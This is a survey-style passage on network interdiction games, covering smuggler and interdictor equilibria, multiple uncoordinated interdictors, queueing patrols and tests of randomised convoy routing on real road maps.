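| Neither sees the other's strategy | 0.847 | 0.77 | 1.72 | 1.98 |
| The interdictor announces the split | Just under 0.847 | 1 | 1.72 | 1.29 |
| The smuggler announces the odds | 0.245 | 0.5 | 2.04 | 2.35 |

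An interdictor who announces a plan that leaves the first target very slightly under-protected attracts every smuggler to it, which cuts the loss by about a third. This works only if the announcement is binding. Otherwise, once the smuggler is sure to choose the first target, the interdictor would want to move the rest of the resource there, and a smuggler who expected that would go to the second target.

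An equilibrium strategy is also no longer a safe one. If the smuggler goes to the second target for a reason the model leaves out, the interdictor's expected loss under the equilibrium split is 4.29. The split in the last row, with 0.245 on the first target and 0.755 on the second, limits the expected loss to 2.35 whatever the smuggler does. An agency with only a vague idea of what smugglers want may reasonably prefer this second split.

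### When more resource makes things worse

Suppose the interdictor's resource gradually increases from zero. Up to ln 2, or about 0.69 units, the interdictor puts all of it on the first target, and the smuggler goes there every time. The interdictor's loss falls from 3 to 1.5. With slightly more than 0.69 units, the smuggler starts going to the second target with probability 3/13, and the loss jumps to 2.31. The loss doesn't return to 1.5 until the interdictor has about 1.55 units.

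An interdictor with one unit would therefore be better off with only 0.69 units, provided the smuggler knew this. Secretly leaving the rest unused wouldn't help, because the smuggler would expect the interdictor to use it. In a zero-sum game, extra resource can never hurt the interdictor.

In *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (2013), Deutsch, Golany and colleagues found the same effect in a game with linear payoffs. An inspector divides a resource among several sites, with a limit on each, and a potential violator chooses whether and where to break the rules. Deutsch and colleagues call the effect a variant of Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down.

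With linear payoffs, each side's strategy at sites where both are active depends only on the other side's payoffs. Suppose that *x* units of resource catch a violator at either of the two targets above with probability *x*. Once both targets are active, the violator chooses the first over the second with odds of 5 to 3, because the inspector's losses there are 3 and 5. The violator's own values of 4 and 2 affect only the inspection plan. The second target becomes active when the resource passes half a unit, and the inspector's loss then jumps from 1.5 to 2.81. A full unit reduces the loss only to 1.875.

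### Costs that only one side pays

Some games that are not zero-sum have the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. Multiplying a player's payoff by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on what the opponent does, doesn't change that player's best responses. Dahan and Amin therefore test whether such changes can make the two payoffs add up to zero. If they can, the original game has the same equilibria as the new one, so its equilibria are interchangeable and linear programming can find them.

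The two-target game can't be converted into a zero-sum game. Rescaling can make the payoffs cancel at the first target, where they are 4 and 3, or at the second, where they are 2 and 5, but not at both. Adding an amount that depends on only one player's choice can't fix the mismatch, because the mismatch depends on both players' choices. The game between toll inspectors and drivers on German motorways can be converted, because the inspectors' gains and the drivers' losses differ only by amounts that depend on the drivers' routes.

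Dahan and Amin's own game passes as well. Their mover sends a flow of goods through a network with limited capacities instead of choosing one path. The interdictor can destroy any set of arcs, and all goods on a broken path are lost. Let *F* be the amount sent, *F*′ the amount that arrives, *T* the transport cost and *C* the cost of the attack. The payoffs are:

- sender: *p*₁*F*′ − *T*
- interdictor: *p*₂(*F* − *F*′) − *C*

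Here *p*₁ is the value of a delivered unit to the sender and *p*₂ the value of a lost unit to the interdictor. To transform the game, divide the sender's payoff by *p*₁ and add *C*/*p*₂, which depends only on the attack. Then divide the interdictor's payoff by *p*₂, subtract *F* and add *T*/*p*₁, which depend only on the flow. The results are

*F*′ − *T*/*p*₁ + *C*/*p*₂ and −*F*′ + *T*/*p*₁ − *C*/*p*₂

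and they add up to zero.

Dahan and Amin set the cost of destroying an arc equal to its capacity and assume that some maximum flow uses only the cheapest paths, at a transport cost of *α* per unit. If *p*₁ is below *α*, the sender sends nothing. If *p*₁ is above *α* but *p*₂ is below 1, the sender sends the maximum flow and the interdictor destroys nothing. If *p*₁ is above *α* and *p*₂ is above 1, both players randomise in every equilibrium. In one equilibrium, the sender sends the maximum flow with probability 1/*p*₂ and nothing otherwise, while the interdictor destroys every arc in a minimum cut with probability 1 − *α*/*p*₁ and nothing otherwise.

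With a maximum flow of 10 units, *α* = 3, *p*₁ = 6 and *p*₂ = 2, the sender sends the flow half the time, the interdictor destroys the cut half the time, and 2.5 units arrive on average. If each delivered unit becomes twice as valuable to the sender, the interdictor has to attack three-quarters of the time to keep the sender indifferent, and the average falls to 1.25 units.

Both players' expected payoffs are zero in every such equilibrium. Each could guarantee zero by doing nothing, but Dahan and Amin (2015) point out in *Network Flow Routing under Strategic Link Disruptions* that both doing nothing isn't an equilibrium. If the interdictor never attacked, the sender would start sending goods.

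When the cheapest paths can't carry the maximum flow, the interdictor may attack an arc that belongs to no minimum cut. In an example from the 2015 paper, the maximum flow uses two paths that cost 4 per unit, while a path that crosses from one to the other costs 3. If *p*₁ is between 3 and 4, only the crossing path is worth using, and the interdictor attacks that path's middle arc, which is not in any minimum cut.

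*Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* handles such cases for any transport and attack costs by solving a minimum-cost flow problem. The solution gives the probability of attacking each arc and the required probability of hitting each path. It is hard to combine the arc probabilities into a lottery over sets of arcs that also hits every path often enough, because two attacks on the same path count only once. The paper proves that such a lottery always exists and shows how to find one in polynomial time. Overlapping inspections made the game with a fixed team of inspectors hard, but here the interdictor can make any number of attacks and pays for each one.

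### Smuggled flows and blocked arcs

In *Strategic Network Interdiction*, Hong and Wooders (2010) swap the roles, so that an adversary sends harmful goods through a network and the agency that runs the network blocks arcs to stop them. Blocking also disrupts legitimate traffic, which hurts the agency and benefits the adversary. In a later paper with the same title, Hong (2011) stresses that the game is neither zero-sum nor strictly competitive, meaning that a change of strategies can help or hurt both players at once.

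The game still passes Dahan and Amin's test. The two payoffs add up to a constant minus the adversary's transport cost, which depends only on the flow, so adding that cost to the agency's payoff and subtracting the constant makes the game zero-sum without changing its equilibria. Hong found equilibria by making each player indifferent between two strategies, but linear programming could also have been used.

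In one of Hong's examples, the minimum cut has capacity 3, each delivered unit does 4 units of damage and costs 1 to carry, and the adversary has plenty of goods. In one equilibrium, the adversary sends the maximum flow a quarter of the time and the agency blocks the minimum cut three-quarters of the time, so the goods get through one time in 16. If the adversary had at most 0.75 units and spread them across the network in proportion to the maximum flow, the agency wouldn't block anything, because stopping so little wouldn't be worth the disruption.

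Hong also derives a power law, in which the probability of a successful attack falls as a fixed power of the damage, and compares it with data on deaths from terrorism. Those data give exponents of about 2.4 to 2.5. The comparison is weak evidence for the model, because the game has a range of equilibria that can produce any exponent from 2 upwards.

### Why the payoffs still matter

Okamoto, Hazon and Sycara (2012), in *Solving Non-Zero Sum Multiagent Network Flow Security Games with Attack Costs*, study a game much closer to the delay model. The sender chooses a flow. Because the arcs have no capacity limits and harm adds up along a path, the flow can also represent the probabilities that a single convoy takes each route. The interdictor makes up to *k* attacks and pays for each one. The sender loses the harm, and the interdictor gains the harm minus the cost of the attacks. Adding that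 cost to the sender's payoff makes the game zero-sum.

If each attack hits one arc, the sender's program is the compact one for delays with the attack costs *C*(*a*) subtracted:

minimise *kθ* + Σ *μ*(*a*)

subject to *θ* + *μ*(*a*) ≥ *P*(*a*)*f*(*a*) − *C*(*a*) on every arc, with *f* a flow of one unit and no variable negative

Okamoto and colleagues' printed version omits the condition that *θ* can't be negative, which is needed because the interdictor may choose not to attack. Unlike costs that count towards a budget, these attack costs can vary by arc without making the game NP-hard. An interdictor who pays for attacks can consider each one separately and choose the *k* most profitable.

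The equivalence preserves the equilibrium strategies but not the payoffs. In Okamoto and colleagues' example, a convoy chooses between two paths and the interdictor can attack one of them. An attack does 102 units of harm to a convoy on the upper path and 3 on the lower. If attacks are free, the convoy takes the upper path with probability 3/105, and the interdictor attacks it with the same probability. If attacking the upper path costs 100, the convoy takes it with probability 103/105. The interdictor still attacks it with probability 3/105, because that makes the convoy indifferent between the paths, and the harm on each path hasn't changed. Raising the cost of the attack therefore leaves the convoy's expected harm at about 2.91.

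The convoy can benefit by letting the interdictor learn how likely it is to take each path. If the convoy takes the upper path with a probability just below 103/105, the interdictor strictly prefers to attack the lower path, which the convoy rarely uses. The expected harm drops from 2.91 to about 0.06.

This only works if the convoy has another path to shift towards. Suppose it has only one path, and the interdictor can attack at one of two places along it. One attack does 5 units of harm and costs 3, and the other does 3 units of harm and costs 1. Either attack leaves the interdictor with a profit of 2, and the convoy has no way to steer the interdictor towards the less harmful one.

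## What changes with several independent interdictors?

Interdictors on the same side can also have different aims. The US-led coalition, Russia, Turkey and Iran all fought Islamic State, which relied heavily on oil smuggling, but they didn't act as one coalition and often didn't share information. *Multi-Agent Decentralized Network Interdiction Games* (Sreekumaran, Hota and colleagues, 2015) introduced a game for such situations. The journal version, *Equilibrium strategies for multiple interdictors on a common network* (2021), uses the Islamic State example. In the game, all interdictors attack arcs of the same network, but each wants to lengthen the shortest path of its own traveller. Each also has its own budget and payoff, unlike a team of inspectors under one command.

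The interdictors move simultaneously with one another, but the travellers move afterwards. Each traveller sees the lengthened arcs and takes the shortest remaining path. The travellers therefore have nothing to hide, and the strategic problem is between allies. If traveller *i* goes from *s*ᵢ to *t*ᵢ, the payoff to interdictor *i* is

min over paths from *s*ᵢ to *t*ᵢ, of Σ *ℓ*(*a*), summed over the arcs *a* on the path

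where *ℓ*(*a*) is the length of arc *a* after all the attacks. There are two versions:

- continuous attacks: *ℓ*(*a*) = *T*(*a*) + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ(*a*)
- all-or-nothing attacks: *ℓ*(*a*) = *T*(*a*) + *P*(*a*) × maxⱼ *x*ⱼ(*a*)

Here *T*(*a*) is the ordinary length of arc *a*, *P*(*a*) is a fixed delay, and *x*ⱼ(*a*) is what interdictor *j* does to the arc. In the first version, *x*ⱼ(*a*) is any amount of delay, and the amounts add up. In the second version, *x*ⱼ(*a*) is 0 or 1, and further attacks on the same arc add no delay. For each interdictor *i*, Σ *c*ᵢ(*a*)*x*ᵢ(*a*) must stay within that interdictor's own budget.

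With continuous attacks, letting the travellers move last doesn't change the interdictors' equilibrium plans. Once the other interdictors' attacks are fixed, each interdictor plays a zero-sum game against its own traveller, and by the minimax theorem the order of moves makes no difference. The order does matter when attacks are all-or-nothing, as on the two-route map.

### Helping and duplicating

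Suppose two travellers leave a port by the same coast road and then turn off onto separate inland roads. Each interdictor has a budget of 11. A unit of delay costs 1.1 on the coast road and 1 on an inland road, so an interdictor can add 10 units to the coast road or 11 to its own traveller's inland road. Delay on the coast road affects both travellers:

| | Second attacks the coast road | Second attacks its inland road |
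|---|---|---|
| First attacks the coast road | 20, 20 | 10, 21 |
| First attacks its inland road | 21, 10 | 11, 11 |

Each interdictor does better by targeting the inland road, whatever the other does. Both therefore get a delay of 11, although each could have had 20.

Interdictors with identical aims can still duplicate each other's attacks. Suppose two agencies want to delay the same traveller, whose only road has two bridges, and each agency can add a delay of 6 at one bridge. They do best by attacking different bridges, for a total delay of 12. If each instead chooses a bridge by tossing a coin, they pick the same one half the time, which causes a delay of only 6, so the average is 9. This is also an equilibrium, because neither agency can do better while the other chooses at random.

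### When is there a pure equilibrium?

Sreekumaran and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium always exists when attacks are continuous. The length of each path rises linearly with an interdictor's attacks, so the shortest path's length is the minimum of several linear functions, which is concave. This means that if an interdictor blends two plans half and half, its traveller's shortest path is at least as long as the average of the shortest-path lengths under the two plans. Rosen proved in 1965 that games with this property have a pure equilibrium.

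All-or-nothing attacks can't be blended, and a pure equilibrium may not exist. In the counterexample, both travellers can use arcs *c* and *d*, which have length 0. The first traveller reaches them by arc *b*, also of length 0, or avoids them by taking arc *a*, of length 7. The second traveller can avoid them by taking arc *f*, of length 1. An attack adds 0.5 to *a*, 2 to *b*, 1.5 to *c* and 6 to *d* or *f*. The first interdictor can afford *b* alone or *a* and *c* together, and the second can afford *d* or *f*. The resulting lengths for the first and second travellers are:

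| | Second attacks *d* | Second attacks *f* |
|---|---|---|
| First attacks *a* and *c* | 7.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| First attacks *b* | 7, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the first interdictor attacks *a* and *c*, the second attacks *f* to block the way around *c* and take advantage of the delay there. That leaves *d* open, and the first does better by attacking *b*. This removes the delay on *c*, so the second goes back to *d*, and the first returns to *a* and *c*. These responses cycle, but Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium. In it, the first interdictor attacks *a* and *c* with probability 2/3, the second attacks *d* with probability 1/2, and the average lengths are 4.5 and 1, respectively.

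If all the interdictors target the same traveller, a pure equilibrium exists even with all-or-nothing attacks. One such equilibrium is the joint plan that makes the traveller's shortest path as long as possible within the separate budgets. No interdictor can gain by deviating from this plan alone, because no change within their budget can make the shortest path any longer.

### Computing an equilibrium

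The shortest-path calculation inside each payoff makes the game awkward to solve directly. Linear programming duality replaces it with a number *y*ᵢ(*v*) for each node *v*, as in the compact program for a single interdictor. Interdictor *i* chooses these numbers along with its attacks:

maximise *y*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ)

subject to *y*ᵢ(*v*) − *y*ᵢ(*u*) ≤ *T*(*a*) + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ(*a*) on every arc *a* from *u* to *v*, and the budget of interdictor *i*

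The sum on the right includes everyone's attacks. In an ordinary game, the other players' choices affect a player's payoff but not which choices are allowed. Here, if another interdictor withdraws an attack, some values of *y*ᵢ are no longer allowed. This makes the game a generalised Nash equilibrium problem. Such problems are usually hard to solve, especially when, as here, each player has different constraints.

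When attacks are continuous and the others' attacks are fixed, each interdictor solves a linear program whose optimality conditions come in pairs. For example, either the interdictor puts no delay on an arc, or delay there is worth as much per unit of money as anywhere else. Together, the interdictors' conditions form a linear complementarity problem. The task is to find non-negative numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, with at least one condition in each pair holding with equality. Sreekumaran and colleagues prove that Lemke's algorithm, a relative of the simplex method, solves this problem in finitely many steps, apart from complications caused by ties.

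In their other method, the interdictors take turns, each making a best response to the others' current attacks. If the attacks stop changing, they form an equilibrium, but on the counterexample above they would cycle forever. With all-or-nothing attacks and a single shared traveller, the process always stops, because every change lengthens the traveller's shortest path and there are only finitely many plans. For continuous attacks, a variant penalises large changes from an interdictor's previous plan.

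Taking turns is often much faster than Lemke's algorithm. On a ladder-shaped network with 50 interdictors, it took 0.8 seconds, compared with 75 for Lemke's algorithm. But convergence can depend on the order of play. With 25 interdictors in their natural order, the attacks hadn't settled after 1,000 rounds, while a random order needed only 13. With the penalty added, the attacks settled in 394 rounds in the natural order. All-or-nothing attacks are harder to compute because every best response requires solving an integer program. On a Chicago road network with 2,950 arcs and ten interdictors, taking turns found a continuous equilibrium in 12 seconds but no all-or-nothing equilibrium within 30 minutes.

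### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures what the interdictors lose by not coordinating:

(total length under the best central plan) ÷ (total length at the worst equilibrium)

The total is the sum of the travellers' shortest paths, and the central planner can pool the budgets. A ratio of 1 means no loss. In the coast road example, if the roads had no length before the attacks, the ratio would be 40/22, or about 1.8. With *F* travellers and *F* interdictors instead of two of each, it would be *F*/1.1, so the price of anarchy has no upper limit. The ratio is lower when the trips are longer to begin with. If each trip had length 100 before any attack, the ratio for two interdictors would be only 240/222, or about 1.08.

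Sreekumaran and colleagues also conclude that there is no upper limit, but their proof has a gap. It uses a ladder on which each unit of delay costs 1 on the rungs and 1 + *ε* on the rails, and it gives a lower bound of (*F* + 1)/(2 + *ε*). The bound exceeds 1 only when *F* is greater than 1 + *ε*, and the strategies in the proof are then no longer an equilibrium. Every route to the last *F* rungs uses the first rail, so the interdictor with the farthest target could take a little delay off each of those rungs and, for the same total cost, add more delay to the rail than it took off any one rung.

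All-or-nothing attacks can make the ratio infinite. In one of their examples, all arcs have length 0, both travellers start at a node with two exits, and each interdictor can lengthen one arc by 1. If the interdictors attack different exits, both travellers are delayed. But a traveller can avoid any single attack, so if neither interdictor attacks, neither can gain by attacking alone. This bad equilibrium depends on the travellers seeing the attacks. A lone interdictor that secretly attacked a random exit would delay its traveller half the time.

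Typical losses are smaller. The 2021 paper tested continuous attacks on random networks with 5 to 25 nodes and three to seven interdictors, using 25 networks for each of 15 combinations of size and density. The average ratio ranged from 1.29 on the smallest networks to 2.83 on sparse networks with 25 nodes, where the highest ratio was 5.46. The ratio tended to rise with the number of nodes and interdictors, but the larger networks also had more interdictors, so the experiments don't separate the two effects.

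The averages are more reliable than the worst cases. For 25 nodes and medium density, the worst ratio was 5.58 in the 2015 version and 2.46 in the 2021 version. The search also covered only ten orders of play per network, so it may have missed worse equilibria. Part of the measured loss comes from separate budgets rather than selfish choices. However, the average ratios were similar in most cases when the central planner had to respect each interdictor's budget.

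### Towns that protect only themselves

In *Attack and interception in networks*, Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta (2023) study a game in which the traveller and the interdictors move at the same time. The traveller is an attacker who chooses a target node and a path to it. Each node is an interdictor that chooses its own probability *x* of intercepting an attack, at a cost of *x*²/2, and cares only about attacks aimed at itself. The equilibrium is unique if all the targets have different values.

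Suppose the attacker can target town 1, worth 0.5, or pass through it to town 2, worth 0.8. The equilibria with and without a central agency are:

| | Interception in town 1 | Interception in town 2 | Chance that town 2 is the target | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each town decides for itself | 0.21 | 0.375 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| One agency decides for both | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

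When town 1 chooses its own defence, it ignores the protection it gives town 2 and intercepts less than half as often as it would under central defence. Central defence makes the attacker worse off on longer lines of towns too. But it can hurt the first town, which pays for interceptions that protect the others, so Bloch and colleagues suggest that this town may need a subsidy to take part.

### One interdictor and a stream of intruders

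A single commander avoids these losses but may face many intruders at once. *Deploying Security Forces to Intercept Threats* (Van der Mijden, 2012) models this as a queueing network, with Somali piracy as the main application. Intruders arrive at random times and pass through a series of nodes, spending a random time at each. The interdictor decides how often patrols visit each node, subject to a limit on the total rate. A patrol removes the intruder being served, if there is one, and the payoff is the rate at which intruders reach their destination.

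If service at node *i* takes an average time of 1/*μ*(*i*) and patrols arrive at rate *λ*(*i*), an intruder gets through the node with probability

*μ*(*i*)/(*μ*(*i*) + *λ*(*i*))

An intruder's chance of getting past a node is the chance that service ends before a patrol arrives, and its chance of completing a route is the product of these chances over the route's nodes. This doesn't depend on how many other intruders are present, since those waiting in the queue are safe until their turn. The model therefore leaves out a concern raised in the thesis, that a second intruder may get past while a patrol is dealing with the first. If a patrol could remove several intruders at once, their number would affect the result, but van der Mijden found no explicit payoff formula for that case.

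The payoff is strictly convex in the patrol rates, so the interdictor has a unique optimal set of rates and doesn't need to randomise over different sets. The intruders' side also has an optimal pure strategy, which divides the stream among the routes. *An interdiction game on a queueing network with multiple intruders* (Laan, van der Mijden and colleagues, 2017) presents the model, and *Games for the Optimal Deployment of Security Forces* (Laan, 2019) gives solutions for three special kinds of network.

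On parallel nodes, the interdictor patrols each node in proportion to its service rate, because intruders would otherwise favour the fast ones. On nodes in a row, the interdictor makes *μ*(*i*) + *λ*(*i*) equal everywhere, which means more patrols at slow nodes, where intruders are exposed for longer. Take two nodes with service rates of 1 and 3 a day, and four patrols a day:

| | Patrols at the slow node | Patrols at the fast node | Chance of getting through |
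|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel nodes | 1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Nodes in a row | 3 | 1 | 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 |

With fewer than two patrols a day, the formula for nodes in a row would give the fast node a negative rate, so the interdictor sends every patrol to the slow node. For several routes that share no nodes, Laan combines the two rules and divides the patrols so that every route is equally risky.

When routes cross, the interdictor can solve a convex program with one constraint per route, though a large network may have too many routes to list. In an example with six crossing routes, the interdictor spends about 81 per cent of a small budget at the crossings, where one patrol can cover several routes. With a budget 100 times as large, that share falls to about 36 per cent, and the rest goes to nodes that lie on only one route.

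## How do equilibrium routes perform on real road maps, and what if the interdictor is misjudged?

Černý and colleagues tested their routing game on three supply runs, using road maps from OpenStreetMap. Two are in Southern California and come from a logistics model that the U.S. Office of Naval Research provided. One goes from the air station at Miramar to Carlsbad, along a highway with many elevated stretches. The other also ends in Carlsbad but starts much further away, at Twentynine Palms. The third is in eastern Ukraine, from Kramatorsk to Niu-York, which was a front-line town in mid-2025.

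The penalty is 3 for an attack on a bridge and 1 for an attack on any other arc. The interdictor's budget ranges from 1 to 6. Attacking an arc far from both ends of the journey takes about one unit of the budget, while attacking one of those closest to either end would take more than the whole budget, so the interdictor can't attack them.

| Supply run | Nodes | Arcs | Time at budget 1 | Time at budget 6 | Rounds at budgets 1 and 6 |
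|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad | 10,440 | 28,316 | 2.4 s | 8.8 s | 37, 99 |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad | 56,410 | 158,676 | 20 s | 84 s | 53, 140 |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York | 5,730 | 18,110 | 1.2 s | 2.7 s | 19, 49 |

The double oracle never needed more than 140 rounds, so the exponential slowdown possible in theory didn't appear. Černý and colleagues measured the times on a server processor rather than the handheld devices they had in mind, but they used their own unoptimised code for the best responses.

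### How many vehicles get through?

Černý and colleagues measured the results by throughput, the chance that a vehicle survives the trip. A vehicle survives an attack at a bridge with probability 0.5 and an attack elsewhere with probability 0.8, and these chances multiply along the route. They compared the equilibrium strategy with two fixed routes: the fastest one, and one that limits the number of attacks at bridges. At a budget of 6, the throughput was:

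| Supply run | Fastest route | Route that limits bridge attacks | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad | 3.1% | 10% | 70% |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad | 1.6% | no improvement | 29% |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York | 8% | 20% | 71% |

The fastest route from Miramar has 54 arcs, 15 of them bridges. The interdictor can attack five of the bridges, which leaves a 0.5⁵, or 3.1 per cent, chance of getting through. On the more cautious route, the interdictor attacks three bridges and one ordinary arc, which leaves a chance of 0.5³ × 0.8, or 10 per cent.

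This comparison assumes the interdictor knows exactly which fixed route the vehicle will take, but knows only the odds of the random ones. That is realistic for a convoy that makes the same run every day. On a single trip, the interdictor might not guess the fixed route, and randomising would then gain less. Černý and colleagues also didn't test simpler ways of randomising, such as picking one of the five fastest routes with equal odds, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on solving the game rather than on randomising in any reasonable way.

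### Penalties and throughput

The 70 per cent figure for the Miramar run does not match the attack counts that Černý and colleagues also report for equilibrium play. At a budget of 6, the vehicle meets no attacks on 14 per cent of trips and one attack at a bridge on the other 86 per cent, which implies a throughput of 57 per cent. Even at that lower figure, equilibrium routes do far better than either fixed route.

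The likely reason is that the players compete over length plus penalties, not throughput. Two attacks can add the same expected penalty but stop very different numbers of vehicles. Suppose one plan hits a single bridge on half of all trips, and another hits three bridges on a route that the vehicle takes one time in six. Both add an expected penalty of 1.5. The first leaves a throughput of 75 per cent and the second about 85 per cent, because a vehicle destroyed by the first hit can't be destroyed again. In the results for the Miramar run at a budget of 3, the list of encounters implies a throughput of 75 per cent, and the throughput table gives 85.

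Even so, a low expected penalty guarantees a certain throughput. An attack at a bridge has a penalty of 3 and halves the chance of survival. An attack elsewhere has a penalty of 1 and multiplies the chance by 0.8, which is slightly better than the cube root of one half. A trip with a total penalty of *K* therefore has a survival chance of at least 2^(−*K*/3). This function is convex, so its average over all trips is at least its value at the average penalty:

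throughput ≥ 2^(−*K̄*/3), where *K̄* is the expected penalty

For the Miramar run at a budget of 6, *K̄* is about 2.6. The equilibrium routes guarantee a throughput of about 54 per cent against any attack within the budget, after allowing for the gap of 0.1 at which the algorithm stops. An interdictor who cared only about destroying vehicles might push the throughput below 70 per cent, but not much below 54.

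### Bottlenecks

The run from Twentynine Palms has the lowest equilibrium throughput because its map offers fewer alternative routes. Highways link small towns across open country, and many routes share the same few bridges. At a budget of 1, the vehicle meets an attack on half of its trips. At a budget of 2, it meets an attack at a bridge on 99 per cent of trips. One would expect this if every sensible route crossed one of two bridges, since one attack would then cover half the traffic and two would cover all of it. At a budget of 4, the vehicle almost always meets one attack at a bridge and two elsewhere.

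Once the interdictor can attack a whole cut, randomising the route can't prevent a hit, but it can still limit the number of hits. This is why the equilibrium achieves 29 per cent, while the fastest route, which is attacked on six of its bridges, achieves only 1.6 per cent.

The Ukrainian road network is denser, and the vehicle avoids every attack on about half of its trips, even at a budget of 6. At that budget, the vehicle meets at least two attacks at bridges or three elsewhere on about one trip in six, according to Černý and colleagues' table. This contradicts their statement that the interdictor never manages more than one attack at a bridge and one elsewhere on this run.

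### Planning for the wrong budget

To find the equilibrium, the traveller has to know the interdictor's budget. Černý and colleagues also tested what happens when the traveller plans for one budget and the interdictor has another. For the Miramar run, the throughput in per cent was:

| Budget planned for | True budget 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 38 |
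| 2 | 83 | 83 | 79 | 71 | 69 | 72 |
| 3 | 83 | 75 | 85 | 77 | 73 | 72 |
| 4 | 86 | 71 | 64 | 75 | 73 | 68 |
| 5 | 86 | 71 | 57 | 63 | 73 | 72 |
| 6 | 86 | 79 | 57 | 61 | 62 | 70 |

The most damaging mistake is to plan for a budget of 1. If the true budget is 2, throughput falls from 90 to 50 per cent, whereas the right plan would have achieved 83. A second attack of the same kind can't explain so large a drop. Under the plan for budget 1, any single attack within that budget adds an expected penalty of about 0.5, and each unit of penalty lowers throughput by at most 20 percentage points. Two such attacks would therefore leave throughput at about 80 per cent.

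The extra damage must come from arcs that the interdictor could not attack with a budget of 1. Throughput would be 50 per cent if all the planned routes shared one such bridge and the interdictor attacked it. In these tests, then, a traveller who underestimates the budget also misjudges which arcs the interdictor can attack.

Overestimating the budget isn't safe either. If the true budget is 3, a plan for 6 achieves only 57 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the right plan. The plan for 6 does better against a budget of 6, at 70 per cent, even though the stronger interdictor can make every attack the weaker one can. This is another effect of adding up penalties. The stronger interdictor picks the attack with the largest expected penalty, which apparently concentrates more of the hits on the same vehicles.

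The same effect explains why a plan for the wrong budget sometimes beats the plan for the right one. Against a true budget of 4, the plan for 3 achieves 77 per cent and the plan for 4 achieves 75. The algorithm's early stopping might account for some differences of this size, but others are much larger. On the run from Twentynine Palms, with a true budget of 3, the plan for 2 achieves 50 per cent and the plan for 3 achieves 38. On the Ukrainian run, with a true budget of 6, the plan for 5 achieves 80 per cent and the plan for 6 achieves 71. A planner who cares mainly about losses would do better to put throughput directly into the payoff, though the penalties would no longer add up arc by arc and the best responses would be harder to compute.

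A planner who has no estimate of the interdictor's budget could plan for a middle value. On the Miramar run, the plan for a budget of 3 has an average throughput of 78 per cent across the six true budgets, compared with 52 per cent for the plan for 1 and 69 per cent for the plan for 6. On the Ukrainian run, the plans for 3, 4 and 5 all average about 79 per cent. The choice matters less on the run from Twentynine Palms, where the averages are between 37 and 43 per cent. Against a budget of 6, even the worst plan in each test beats the fixed routes by a wide margin.

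These tests vary only the budget. The interdictor always knows the traveller's odds and responds to them without error, and the traveller always knows the penalties and attack costs. Černý and colleagues didn't test the routes against human opponents, who may attack the wrong bridges or find tactics the model leaves out.

### When the players have different maps

Players can also be wrong about the network itself. In *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Information* (Bailey and Bayrak, 2008), the evader and the interdictor have different information about the network. The game is sequential, so the interdictor attacks first and the evader then takes the path that looks shortest. An interdictor who knows the evader's mistaken beliefs can exploit them. In computational tests, the interdictor did better than in the standard game, where both players have the same information.

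On the two-route map, the roads have lengths of 10 and 12, and an attack adds 6. Suppose the traveller wrongly believes that the long road has length 17, and the interdictor openly attacks the short road. The traveller compares 16 with 17 and stays on the short road, travelling 16, the same distance as if the traveller had announced that route in advance. With a correct map, the traveller would have switched to the long road and travelled only 12.

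Punla-Green, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Uncertainty*, use the same approach for an interdictor who doubts the equipment. This game is also sequential. The interdictor places sensors, the evader takes the shortest path according to the sensors' advertised performance, and the interdictor then evaluates that path on the assumption that the sensors fall short. If each sensor *a* on the path promises to add *r*(*a*) and may fall short by up to *ρ*(*a*), the simplest version of the model credits the sensors with

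Σ *r*(*a*) − √(Σ *ρ*(*a*)²), summed over the attacked arcs on the path

The square root reflects an assumption that a few sensors may fail badly or many may fail slightly, but they won't all be at their worst together. If one sensor has a nominal effect of 10 and may fall short by 6, the interdictor counts it as 4. Two sensors on the same path with nominal effects of 5 each, which may each fall short by 3, count together as 10 − √18, or about 5.8. The model therefore discourages plans that depend on a single device.

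It also requires the evader to trust the advertised figures. Punla-Green and colleagues consider this reasonable when the evader can learn nothing new about the chance of evasion by watching the network on the day, but less reasonable for roads, where a driver can see the traffic, weather and closures.

In *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information*, the interdictor starts with incomplete information about the network, while the evader knows all of it. In each period, the interdictor blocks up to *k* of the arcs observed so far, and the evader takes the shortest remaining path. That path may reveal new arcs or their costs to the interdictor, which helps with the next attack.

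An evader who always takes the shortest path reveals the best roads first, while one who plans ahead might take a longer route now to keep a good road secret for later. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2018) considers both kinds of evader. In these repeated games, as in the others in this group, the evader moves after seeing the attack, so the results don't carry over directly to hidden attacks.

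### When the traveller makes mistakes

The interdictor's equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game whichever path the traveller takes, so the traveller's mistakes can't hurt the interdictor. But an interdictor who assumes a perfect traveller may miss a better attack.

Gutfraind, Hagberg and colleagues, in *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader*, give an example from the sequential game. Four paths lead to the target. Three of them, with lengths 8, 8 and 9, share their last arc, and the fourth is a direct arc of length 8.01. The interdictor can remove one arc. Against a perfect traveller, the best choice is to remove the shared arc, which raises the shortest path length from 8 to 8.01.

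Suppose the traveller can't distinguish between paths whose lengths are within 25 per cent of the shortest, and picks one of them at random. The average length is about 8.25 before the attack. The textbook attack removes the shared arc, which forces the traveller onto the direct arc and shortens the average trip to 8.01. The interdictor would do better to cut one of the paths of length 8, which raises the average to about 8.34.

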